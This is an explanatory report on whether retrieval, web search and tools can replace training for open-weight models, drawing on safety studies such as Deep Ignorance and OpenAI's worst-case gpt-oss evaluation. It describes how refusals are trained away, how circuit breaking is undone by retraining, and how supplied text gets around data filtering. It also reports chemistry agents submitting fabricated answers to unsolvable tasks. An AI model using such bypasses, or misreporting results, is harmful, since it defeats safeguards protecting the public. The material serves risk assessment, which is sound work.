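Most of these models are small and several are years old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. But for facts in a fixed collection, retrieval usually did better than training on the raw text and gave much of the benefit of more careful training. Retrieval can therefore make up for much of what a user loses by being unable to retrain a refusal-free model.

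### Facts, concepts and reasoning

Retrieval works best when a passage states the missing fact. One of Singh and colleagues' models gave 1977 as the year the first Australian prime minister was elected, but correctly gave 1901 when it had retrieved passages. On school arithmetic problems, retrieval made almost no difference, even when the researchers put the correct answer into the search query. These problems already contain nearly everything needed to solve them. The search mostly returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, and only occasionally something useful, such as the number of pints in a gallon.

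Retrieval can partly replace training for questions that combine several facts. Hauck and colleagues wrote 30 questions about Aventuria that no single section could answer, and three experts on the game rated the replies. The large model without the books averaged 1.2, and the smaller model with them averaged about 3.0. That score can't be compared exactly with the 3.9 for single-section questions, because the raters were different and there were so few questions. But among the settings with retrieval, turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning gave the best result on the single-section questions and tied for the worst on the combined ones. Combining several facts takes more reasoning than copying one from a passage.

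*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 expert-written questions about inertial confinement fusion, in which a laser or other driver compresses a capsule of fuel until it fuses. Gemma 4, a fairly small open-weight model from Google, scored 34.7 out of 100 without documents, and 48.5 and 49.4 with two systems that searched the literature. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, scored 63.2 without documents, and 63.9 and 64.5 with the same two systems, differences small enough to be chance.

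Retrieval closed about half the gap between the two models. GPT-5.4 still had plenty of room to improve, so it probably already knew most of what it could learn from the literature and lost points elsewhere, likely in calculation. Numerical questions were the hardest type for every model, and the AI judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.4 and may calculate better, but it is the only model in these retrieval experiments anywhere near the current frontier.

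Further training had a similar limit. Radha and colleagues trained an older 49-billion-parameter model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on roughly a million questions and answers, most of them on general mathematics and science. Its overall score rose by 10.7 points, with gains of 18.4 points on qualitative questions but only 4.4 on numerical ones. This improvement can't be compared with Gemma 4's gain from retrieval because the models and documents were different. The results do suggest that weak calculation is hard to fix with more domain text, whether the model is trained on the text or retrieves it.

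It is less clear whether retrieval can replace training for concepts. A passage can define a concept, but the model has to understand the definition, and someone has to search for the right idea. These difficulties may explain the results of *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026). Textbook passages did not significantly help either a general 4-billion-parameter model or one with medical training answer questions from US medical licensing exams, and the medical training helped more than the textbooks did. An exam question often describes a patient without naming the disease, so a search may miss the page about it. The medical training may also have covered material that the textbooks left out, and the study doesn't settle which explanation is right.

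People can also write some skills down. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a store of worked reasoning procedures that a model can consult while solving a problem. The researchers tested it on a model already trained on a similar collection. The store raised the model's score on competition mathematics from 65.8% to 70.8% and on programming from 38.0% to 39.5%, but lowered a third score from 55.3% to 53.4%. They caution that the comparison was not fully controlled, partly because their store held only about a tenth of the original collection. Retrieved text can therefore help with reasoning when it shows how to solve a similar problem, but the model still has to recognise the similarity and carry out the steps.

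## Models trained without hazardous knowledge

Removing a model's refusals can only expose knowledge already in its weights. Some developers therefore remove documents about hazardous subjects from the training data, a practice called data filtering. If this works, the model can't answer questions on those subjects from memory, even without refusals. But a user could supply the missing documents along with the question.

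O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they filtered out documents related to biological threats. The models had the same design and training settings, so differences in what they knew should come from the filtering.

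### What the filters removed

The researchers started from scientific papers that the makers of a biology benchmark had labelled as dual-use, meaning that their contents could help people cause harm as well as prevent it. A language model picked out technical terms from these papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were fairly specific to the papers.

The stronger of the two main filters removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the main training corpus and 9.36% of a smaller, more scientific collection used at the end of training. The weaker filter applied the same rule to the main corpus. For the final collection, it also used a small classifier to check each flagged document and restore some of them, so it removed only 4.96%.

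Most of the removed text was probably harmless. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. More than a third of that test set was relevant. The share on the web is surely much smaller, so an even larger part of what the filter flagged there must have been irrelevant.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Its questions cover biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The benchmark is easy to game: always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all got the same 32% of questions right when given only the options. The researchers dropped those questions, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model is given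 each option separately, and the option it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on either version. The table also includes scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
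| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and they lost little or no general knowledge. But even the unfiltered model knew only about 24% of the answers when it saw the options, after a correction for lucky guesses. The filtered models knew 12% to 14%. The researchers had stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full benchmark, so the filters had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out.

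Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reported a 33% fall in accuracy, relative to random guessing, on a test of harmful capabilities. If that refers to the margin above guessing, the comparable falls for O'Brien and colleagues' models are 42% and 50% with the answer options shown. Casper and colleagues note that filtering proved ineffective in gpt-oss, and suggest it works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. A technical fact may appear in only a few documents, which a filter can remove, but a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude.

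### The same questions with the answer supplied

O'Brien and colleagues built their retrieval test from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers in the dual-use collection. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each abstract and asked for questions with a single correct answer. An expert should know the answer without the abstract, while a non-expert should find the question hard without it and trivial with it. They then tested each model twice, closed-book with only the question and open-book with the abstract in its context.

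*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that co-led the research, reports that the filtered model scored close to chance in the closed-book test. In the open-book test it did much better, scoring slightly below the unfiltered model. The post suggests that the best performance may come from having knowledge in both the weights and the context, which would explain the remaining gap.

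The post compares the open-book test to retrieval with a perfect search. In the formula from the section on retrieval, r is 1 because the model always gets the right passage, so the score depends only on u, the model's accuracy given that passage. Filtering greatly reduced what the model could answer without documents, but it hardly changed u.

O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier paper that anticipated this problem. In *Ununlearning* (2024), Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argued that knowledge removed from a model can return through the context. They were writing about unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget something it knows. A model made to forget everything about Invar would still understand metals, heat and length, so a short passage about an iron-nickel alloy that barely expands when heated would let it advise the clockmaker again. With an unlearned model, the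 passage might merely revive traces left in the weights. That explanation is much less plausible for the filtered models, which had seen few of the relevant documents in the first place.

The previous section left open whether a model must understand a field's concepts before it can use the field's documents. These results make it less likely that a model needs to understand the specialised concepts, but they don't settle whether it needs the basic ones. The filters kept every document with fewer than two listed terms, so the models could still learn ordinary biology from textbooks, news and encyclopaedias. A model trained without any biology might have done much worse on the same abstracts.

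The same result could be useful for a closed model. A developer could train the model without data on a hazardous subject, then connect it to a library on that subject only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. This can't work for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can connect whatever library they like.

### Why circuit breaking blocked the answers

Some of the filtered models also had a defence called circuit breaking, and these resisted giving correct answers even when they had the abstract.

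Each layer of a model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use to produce a response. Circuit breaking retrains a finished model so that these activations become useless when the text concerns a particular subject. O'Brien and colleagues added small components at six of the model's 32 layers. They trained these components to leave the activations for harmless text unchanged and to make those for text about the target subject orthogonal to the original ones, which means that the inner product of the old and new lists is zero. For example, (1, −2) is orthogonal to (2, 1) because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0, though the real lists have 4,096 numbers. The new activations no longer carry the information that later layers need, so the model can't interpret text about the subject.

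This explains the different results on the open-book test. Filtering limits what the weights store, but the model can still read about the subject as it would any other. Circuit breaking disrupts the model's use of the information, whether it comes from the weights or from a document. It would presumably also stop a biologist from using the model to summarise a legitimate paper on the subject.

Circuit breaking is also easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on 305 million tokens from dual-use biology papers, the collection the benchmark's makers had used to write questions. EleutherAI reports that the model with circuit breaking alone returned to the unfiltered model's score after only a little of this training, while the filtered models still scored noticeably lower at the end. Retraining on Wikipedia articles, with no special biology content, also quickly made circuit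 breaking ineffective, but it did not change what the filtered models knew.

This is a particular problem for refusal-free models. People often remove refusals by retraining the model, and if training on unrelated Wikipedia text can undo circuit breaking, that retraining may well undo it too, even if unintentionally. Filtering would survive the retraining, but supplying the text to the model gets around it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested held when they retrained a model on the subject and then also gave it the text.

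The researchers also tried to defend the models by filling the gap in their knowledge with false information. They had Claude rewrite the dual-use papers with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the benchmark. They suspect that text resembling real biology helped the models guess, even though its facts were wrong.

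Supplying text is also far less work than retraining. An abstract is a few hundred tokens long, about a millionth of what the researchers used for retraining, and the user doesn't need experience training models. But the user has to find a suitable text for every new question, while retraining is done once.

### What the open-book test doesn't measure

The open-book questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had read the abstract. This suited the researchers' purpose of finding out whether a filtered model can use supplied information at all. But the test is a poor way to compare a model that knows a field with one that doesn't, because if a non-expert can answer nearly every question, an expert has almost no room to score higher.

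The multiple-choice format may also have helped. Given an abstract and a few options, a model can sometimes answer correctly by picking the option whose wording is closest to the abstract, without understanding either. Questions that require a written answer, or a conclusion that the abstract doesn't state, would be harder to answer this way.

The models didn't have to search for anything either, and prior knowledge probably matters most in searching. Suppose the clockmaker asks why a clock runs slow in summer. A model that knows about thermal expansion can search for pendulum rods and low-expansion alloys, while one that doesn't may search for oil, dust or worn gears and find many documents that don't help. Both models might answer perfectly if given the page about Invar. In the *BrowseComp-Plus* experiments, GPT-4.1 used the evidence well but mostly failed to find it, so the two abilities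 can differ greatly even within one model.

The test also didn't require judgement about sources. Each abstract was relevant, and nothing in the context contradicted it. In a real search, an expert can often recognise an outdated figure or an implausible claim that a newcomer may accept. For instance, the two expansion figures for Invar would confuse a reader who didn't know about its extra-pure grades.

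A filtered model that comes close to an unfiltered one on single questions could still fall well behind on a long project, because small differences in accuracy compound over many steps. If one model handles each step correctly 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, the first will finish ten independent steps without an error about 60% of the time and the second only about 35%.

Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, list this comparison among the open problems for open-weight models. They want to know how a model ignorant of a field and one competent in it differ on complex, realistic tasks when both can retrieve documents. Human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers on the web, so they expect the same may be true of language models. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

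A fair test would compare two models that differ only in whether they learned the field, which is why the *Deep Ignorance* models are valuable. Both would use the same search tool and documents. The experimenters would record how often each model found the right text and how often it answered correctly, so they could tell whether a filtered model fails to find the documents, which a better search would fix, or misreads them because it lacks something search can't supply. A harmless subject such as metallurgy would work as well as biology and would let the researchers publish the whole test.

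But the existing models may be too weak for this. They have 6.9 billion parameters, trained on far less text than current models, and had no training in following instructions or acting as agents. Poor performance on a long task might therefore come from general weakness rather than ignorance of the field. A stronger filtered model might also use documents better than these did, as larger models generally do.

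The competent model may not do much better. A model that knows little about a field may search more, as Cohen and colleagues' models trained without names did, while a model that knows the field moderately well may answer from memory when it should search. But Cohen and colleagues' models lacked names rather than a whole field's concepts, and they were even smaller, so they are only weak evidence.

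Even a filtered model that handled the whole task well might not give its user much advantage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can connect a search tool to a model can also use that tool directly.

### Filtering in protein models

For some models, such as protein language models, retraining is a more obvious threat to filtering than retrieval is. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn by filling in hidden letters in millions of such chains written as strings of letters. They can then help researchers estimate, for example, how a mutation would change what a protein does.

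*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors at the UK AI Security Institute, compares models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters trained with and without viral proteins. The researchers tested how well the models' rankings of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it almost unchanged for other proteins.

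Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. The researchers note that studies of fairly small language models have also found this pattern. If it continues at greater sizes, filtering will look increasingly effective on closed-book tests. But larger models also tend to use documents better, so retrieval might restore more of what filtering removed.

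Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the filtered models' lost performance by training them on the proteins they had left out. This cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model, but the cost rose with model size and could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Scale AI and its research partners had already reported that harmful knowledge may persist in biological models despite filtering, and that common techniques can recover it.

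They also estimate that one retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, so the computing cost isn't much of a barrier for language models of that size either. Finding suitable data may be harder. Most protein sequences are public, but retraining a language model on a hazardous subject requires a large and well-chosen collection of text. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle this is.

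Retraining was the natural threat to test because these protein models take protein sequences as input, so nobody can give them a paper and ask a question about it. Their skill also comes from patterns across a very large number of sequences, and a single sequence doesn't state what a mutation will do the way an abstract states the answer to a question. Supplied text is a better substitute for training when it can state what the model is missing, so in language models it makes up for missing facts better than for weak reasoning.

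Some newer protein models look up related sequences when they make a prediction. Maiwald and colleagues did not test any of them, but they warn that filtering may be less effective for such models, and that retrieval could bypass it with even fewer resources than retraining.

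## Web search in published tests of open-weight models

A model with web search can draw on far more text than the single abstracts in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, but it has to find the useful part itself. OpenAI tested this in detail on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Browsing helped most on questions about rare facts and very little on finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures. But OpenAI also trained the model to browse better, so the results don't fully show whether search is enough without further training. To find out, a tester has to run the same weights with and without search.

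gpt-oss-120b certainly had facts to look up. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it answered 16.8% of about 4,000 short factual questions correctly without browsing. It answered another 78.2% wrongly, so it declined only about 5%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b got 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong. OpenAI notes that browsing tends to reduce such errors, but it ran this test only without a browser.

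### Four versions of one model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, set out to learn how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become in an attacker's hands. Their imagined attacker has machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, enough to retrain the model but not to build one like it. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took the attacker's role and tested four versions in biology:

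- the released model, which refuses dangerous requests and which OpenAI had already taught to use a browser
- a version without refusals, which they trained by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests
- a version without refusals that also browses the web
- a version that browses and has extra biology training, based on public question sets, expert data and laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors

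The researchers used four tests of their own. One has multiple-choice questions about specialist know-how that rarely appears in print, and another requires long written answers about biological threats. In the other two, the model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. One uses published procedures, and the other uses procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that are not online.

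The paper presents its scores in charts, so the figures below come from an online summary, Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and are best treated as approximate. Most fit the paper's text. An exception is the score of o3, a closed OpenAI model, on specialist know-how. The paper puts the fully trained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, while the summary puts it about one point behind.

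| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Specialist know-how | Long answers on threats | Errors in published procedures | Errors in unpublished procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 68.0% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Without refusals | 67.0% | 62.5% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Without refusals, with browsing | 75.4% | 66.9% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| The same, with extra biology training | 75.7% | 71.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% |

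Removing refusals greatly raised only one of the four scores. The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused the requests, and without refusals it scored 62.5% from what it already knew. The other three scores changed little because the released model had rarely refused on those tests. The score on published procedures fell by four points, but that is only about four of the 108 questions and may be chance.

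Browsing then added 8.4 points on specialist know-how, 4.4 on long answers, 3.1 on published procedures and 0.9 on unpublished ones. The last gain is too small to mean much, because the test has 52 questions, each worth almost two points. Search should also help least on this test, because no web page describes the unpublished procedures. The model can find only related material and has to work out the error itself.

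Extra biology training improved scores less than browsing did on specialist know-how, and about as much on the other tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. They also had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise its scores. It should have corrected some random mistakes, so the model's errors more likely came from consistent gaps in its knowledge or reasoning.

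Even the fully trained version remained well below experts at finding errors. It scored 28.2% on published procedures, compared with 42% for the median scientist with a PhD and laboratory experience. It scored 25.7% on unpublished ones, where OpenAI put the 80th-percentile expert at 36.4%. These questions describe a failed result and ask what to change. A search may find facts about each step, but the model still has to infer the cause from the result.

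### Whether search or training made the difference

The browsing version differs from the version without refusals in two ways. It has a browser and, judging by the paper's description, further training in using one. Its gain therefore has two parts:

total gain = gain from search with the old weights + gain from further training with search on

Suppose a refusal-free model scores 50% alone, 54% with a browser, and 57% with a browser after being trained to use it. Connecting the browser adds four points, but someone who sees only the first and last scores might credit search with all seven. As long as the training doesn't make a model worse at browsing, the published gains are an upper limit on what the same browser would have added without that training.

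The study also includes DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, with and without browsing. OpenAI did not retrain R1, but the two versions may still have different weights, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of browsing. The version with browsing was Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service. Wallace and colleagues inferred from a news report and posts by Perplexity's chief executive that R1 powered it, and they acknowledge that the company may have fine-tuned the model for browsing. The report and posts date from January and February 2025, while the R1 tested without browsing came out in May. OpenAI also acknowledges that the browsing software used for R1 introduced some uncertainty.

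SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran both models on its own tests. These cover work with particular human pathogens, basic methods of molecular biology, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. The scores again come from Papernotes.

| Model | Pathogens | Basic methods | Rare knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss without refusals | 48.7% | 47.9% | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss without refusals, with browsing | 54.2% | 48.5% | 49.6% |
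| The same, with extra biology training | 53.6% | 48.8% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, no browsing | 44.1% | 43.0% | 26.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 50.6% | 44.3% | 43.1% |

The table leaves out a fourth test, on virology, because the summary's figures for it don't match the paper's account and one figure is missing. According to those figures, browsing lowered gpt-oss's score by four points, so leaving the test out may make search look somewhat better than it was.

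Browsing helped both models most on rare knowledge and least on basic methods. It raised R1's score on rare knowledge by 16.4 points, enough to match gpt-oss without browsing. Both models still had room to improve on basic methods, where they got fewer than half the questions right. Their gains there were probably small because practical laboratory questions often have no web page that answers them.

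The fusion benchmark discussed earlier gives cleaner evidence that search can help without training. Searching the literature improved Gemma 4's performance considerably with no change to its weights, but did little for the stronger GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's closed models raise the same problem of separating the effects of tools from those of training. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing severe risks, OpenAI classes a model as High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI judged o3 to be below that level. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes as a new model in the same family as o3, with a browser, a terminal and multi-step research. OpenAI treated the agent as High. Because both the model and the tools were new, the change in classification can't show how much search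 contributed, though OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology risk tests.

### An uneven comparison with other open models

On SecureBio's tests, the fully trained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points above R1 with browsing and, on average, about the same as o3. It generally did worse than o3 on OpenAI's own tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, also concludes that the net new harm is limited.

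The comparison was uneven, though, because two other open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, had neither a browser nor any malicious training. OpenAI still found them competitive with the fully trained gpt-oss. Giving them the same help would probably have raised their scores, which strengthens the case that releasing gpt-oss added little. It also means the study understates what someone could do with the best open-weight models of the time. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could lead to a dangerous level of capability even if each adds very little, so they recommend considering the absolute risk as well.

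### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned. It reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous text and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on about twice as much biology text. The two models did about equally well in biology. The researchers suggest that training gpt-oss on more biology text may therefore not quickly improve it for an attacker.

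This was not a controlled experiment, because o4-mini may differ from gpt-oss in many other ways. Halving is also far weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. If a developer drops half of all documents at random, a fact that appears in ten documents has about a one in a thousand chance of being lost, while a fact in only one document has a one in two chance. Halving should therefore remove mostly obscure facts, which browsing seems best at restoring.

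### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them marked urgent. One recommendation was to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. OpenAI's response included separate scores for the version without refusals, which readers need to distinguish the effect of removing refusals from the effect of browsing.

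METR also asked for more checks on the test with published procedures, because o3 had exceeded the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR counted eight of its recommendations as carried out and a ninth as partly addressed.

Its main remaining concern was that OpenAI has not published how well a model must do to count as High. OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't check how close gpt-oss came to High, or whether it would have reached that level with a better search system.

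The review was also narrow: OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. None of METR's urgent recommendations was to test search with unchanged weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, though it reports that its conclusions stayed the same.

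### How search distorts a test

A model with a browser may find the test's own answers. Once researchers publish a benchmark, copies and discussions of it can appear online, and a search for the question may lead straight to the answer key. Suppose this happens for a share q of the questions, and the model would otherwise get a share a of them right:

reported score = q + (1 − q)·a

If a model with search would score 50% without leaks, and the answers to 5% of the questions leak, the reported score is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.50, or 52.5%. The score without search doesn't change, so the extra 2.5 points look like a benefit of search. Many of the gains in the gpt-oss study are only a few points, so even a small leak could account for a large part of them.

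OpenAI blocked websites that might contain answers, used a classifier to flag possible cheating, and had people review every flagged case. In the hacking exercises, Wallace and colleagues also blocked pages that contained a solution or, in most cases, the exercise's name, and they saw no cheating. These measures work well against known sites and obvious copying, but they could miss a reworded answer on an unlisted page.

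Blocking websites can also remove legitimate help. The test with published procedures introduces an error into a real procedure, and OpenAI blocked a site that hosts such procedures. Looking up the original would defeat the purpose of the test, but a sensible person in a laboratory would do that first. The score therefore measures how well the model can diagnose the error, and probably understates how often someone with an unrestricted browser would find it. Using unpublished procedures keeps the answer off the web, but it also rules out the easiest way for search to help.

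A weak search system can also make a score too low, as keyword search did in the *BrowseComp-Plus* experiments. Wallace and colleagues used fairly basic tools and note that agents that track their progress and delegate parts of a task might have done better.

A model may also fail to use the browser at all. In the hacking exercises, gpt-oss didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. A small gain from search can therefore mean that the web had nothing useful, that the search engine missed the useful pages, or that the model didn't search.

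### Stronger models in 2026

SecureBio has since given similar tests to much stronger closed models. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a model that OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026. The model scored higher than any human expert on all four knowledge tests. It got 68% on the test of rare knowledge, about 20 points more than the fully trained gpt-oss with a browser had scored a year earlier. The comparison is rough because SecureBio had expanded that test from 70 questions to 96 by April 2026.

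GPT-5.6 Sol also scored about 68% on rare knowledge without Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as an agent, so the software made no visible difference on this test. That fits GPT-5.4's small gain from searching the fusion literature, but agent software does more than search, so this comparison doesn't test search directly. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on protein design in April 2026, it gave all the models web search and other tools, so the effect of search can't be isolated from those scores.

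Open-weight models of this strength would probably gain less from looking up established biology, because their weights would hold more of it. They might also search better than gpt-oss did, which would increase the gain. However much knowledge its weights hold, a model still needs search for findings published after its training, and tests of established knowledge give little idea of how much search would help with those findings.

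## Tools that calculate, look up data and act

Tools can search the web, do calculations, fetch records from a database, or act outside the conversation, for example by running a program on another computer. They can make up for some of the skills a model lacks, as well as missing facts. But the model still has to choose the right tool, give it the right inputs and recognise a wrong result.

### How a model calls a tool

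A model has to do any further work on a retrieved passage itself, whereas a tool can do some of that work for it. The software that connects a model to its tools, often called a harness, first puts each tool's name, purpose and required inputs in the context. The model must then call tools in a fixed format. *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales* (2026) divides a call into an action, which names the tool, and an action input, which gives the values. The harness runs the tool and returns the result. In the design that *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes, this loop continues until the model considers the task done or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

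Suppose the clockmaker asks how much time a clock will lose each day if the room warms by 10 degrees Celsius. A longer pendulum swings more slowly, and for small changes the daily loss in seconds is:

loss = ½ × α × ΔT × 86,400

Here α is the rod's expansion per degree, ΔT is the rise in temperature, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A clock with a steel rod that expands by 12 millionths per degree loses about 5.2 seconds a day, and one with an Invar rod loses about 0.5.

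A small model may not have learned this formula, or may get the arithmetic wrong. If it has a tool for this calculation, it only needs to write a call such as `daily_loss(expansion=0.000012, warming=10)`. The program returns 5.2, and the model reports this to the clockmaker.

The formula and the arithmetic are now in the program, but the model still relies on its weights to choose this tool over, for example, one that calculates the length of a rod, and to set the inputs. If the clockmaker describes the same warming as 18 degrees Fahrenheit and the model enters 18, the program returns 9.3 seconds without an error message. That answer looks reasonable, so the model probably won't detect the mistake. If the model enters 12 instead of 12 millionths, the program returns a loss of more than five million seconds a day. Any model that has learned the length of a day should detect that mistake, because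 a day has only 86,400 seconds.

If the program itself is accurate, the chance of a correct answer is roughly:

P(correct) = t·i

The first term, t, is the chance that the model picks the right tool, and i is the chance that it then sets the inputs correctly. With made-up values of 0.95 and 0.90, P(correct) is 85.5%. If the model detects half of its errors and retries once with the same odds, this rises to about 92%.

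A general tool such as a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, leaves more for the model to do. The interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model has to supply the formula, either from its training or by looking it up.

### Medical calculators

Doctors use many standard formulas, for example to estimate a patient's risk of a disease. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* reviews an experiment by Goodell and colleagues, who gave agents a calculator for each kind of task. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on Meta's Llama models and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on OpenAI's GPT models. The calculators also worked better than retrieval or a code interpreter alone.

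*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) reports that calculators improved the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, considerably more than training did. The model picked out the values from a patient's notes, and a calculator computed the result. Accuracy was 86.7% with both calculators and training for the task, 83.7% with calculators alone, and 69.5% with training alone.

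Setting the inputs still caused errors. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points when the researchers removed the worked examples and the descriptions of each calculator's required inputs, including their units.

However, GPT-5.5, a much stronger closed model, wrote the small model's calculators. Once a strong model or a human expert has written a program, a weak model can use it offline without being able to write it.

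Developers can build such programs from research papers. *AgentMD* used a language model to turn abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, into more than 2,000 calculators. A sample of 100 calculators passed 91.6% of the tests run on them. A model that uses these calculators without checking them will repeat any errors they contain.

### Removing the tools

Researchers can measure how much each tool contributes by removing one at a time. *HeartAgent* (2026) tests a system for diagnosing heart conditions this way, using three open-weight models. The rate at which the system's top three suggestions included the correct diagnosis fell by an average of 9.5% without a curated knowledge base, 4.6% without a collection of past cases, and 3.6% without websites.

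These appear to be relative falls, so the losses in percentage points are smaller. With Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, removing websites lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 57.6%. The quality of the system's explanations fell more, by 18.4% without the knowledge base.

A tool can be useful even if removing it lowers accuracy only slightly, because the remaining tools may partly replace it. *AgentHop* (2026) tested agents on questions that require following citations from one scientific paper to another. GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, answered 48.6% correctly without tools, 79.3% with every tool except keyword search, and 82.5% with all seven tools. Keyword search added only 3.2 points, but the agent could already find papers by following references. Search might help far more if the agent couldn't follow references. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, gained 10 points from search and reached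 64.8% with all the tools, well above GPT-5.3 Codex's score without tools.

*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 75 specialised tools on 1,078 chemistry tasks, such as working out a compound's structure from measurements, and measured the effect of removing all the tools at once. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 with tools and 0.239 without. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.389 with tools and 0.194 without. About 70 tasks require running experiments or simulations and are presumably impossible without tools, but they account for less than 0.03 of GLM-5.3's gain.

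All 14 models scored between 0.129 and 0.242 without tools, and between 0.302 and 0.545 when given the same tools. The models that did best with tools generally gained the most from them. Tools widened the differences between models, and a test without tools would have missed most of those differences.

Even the best agents often failed to recognise wrong results. In one case, a tool showed that an agent's preferred structure had the wrong chemical formula, but the agent still ranked it first. In another, the software rejected half of an agent's planned calculations because they would take too long, so the agent estimated the missing part and submitted an answer twice the correct value. Seven tasks had no solution, so the correct response was to submit nothing. The agents proposed a solution in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after concluding that no answer could meet the requirements.

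### RAND's test of biological software

Specialised biological software can be hard to use without training. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues), published by RAND in June 2026, assessed whether agents can make up for a user's lack of expertise. It tested four closed models and three open-weight ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

The first part tested whether agents could choose a suitable program. The researchers wrote 61 questions and asked each one both with and without a list of 53 programs. The agents could search the web. On the 32 questions that only described what a program should do, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and all did slightly worse without it. On the 29 questions that described a broader goal, many scores were between about 30% and 70%.

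Refusals explain part of this drop, especially for the closed models, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the second may have been harder. The results don't show that adding a goal to the same question would lower the score.

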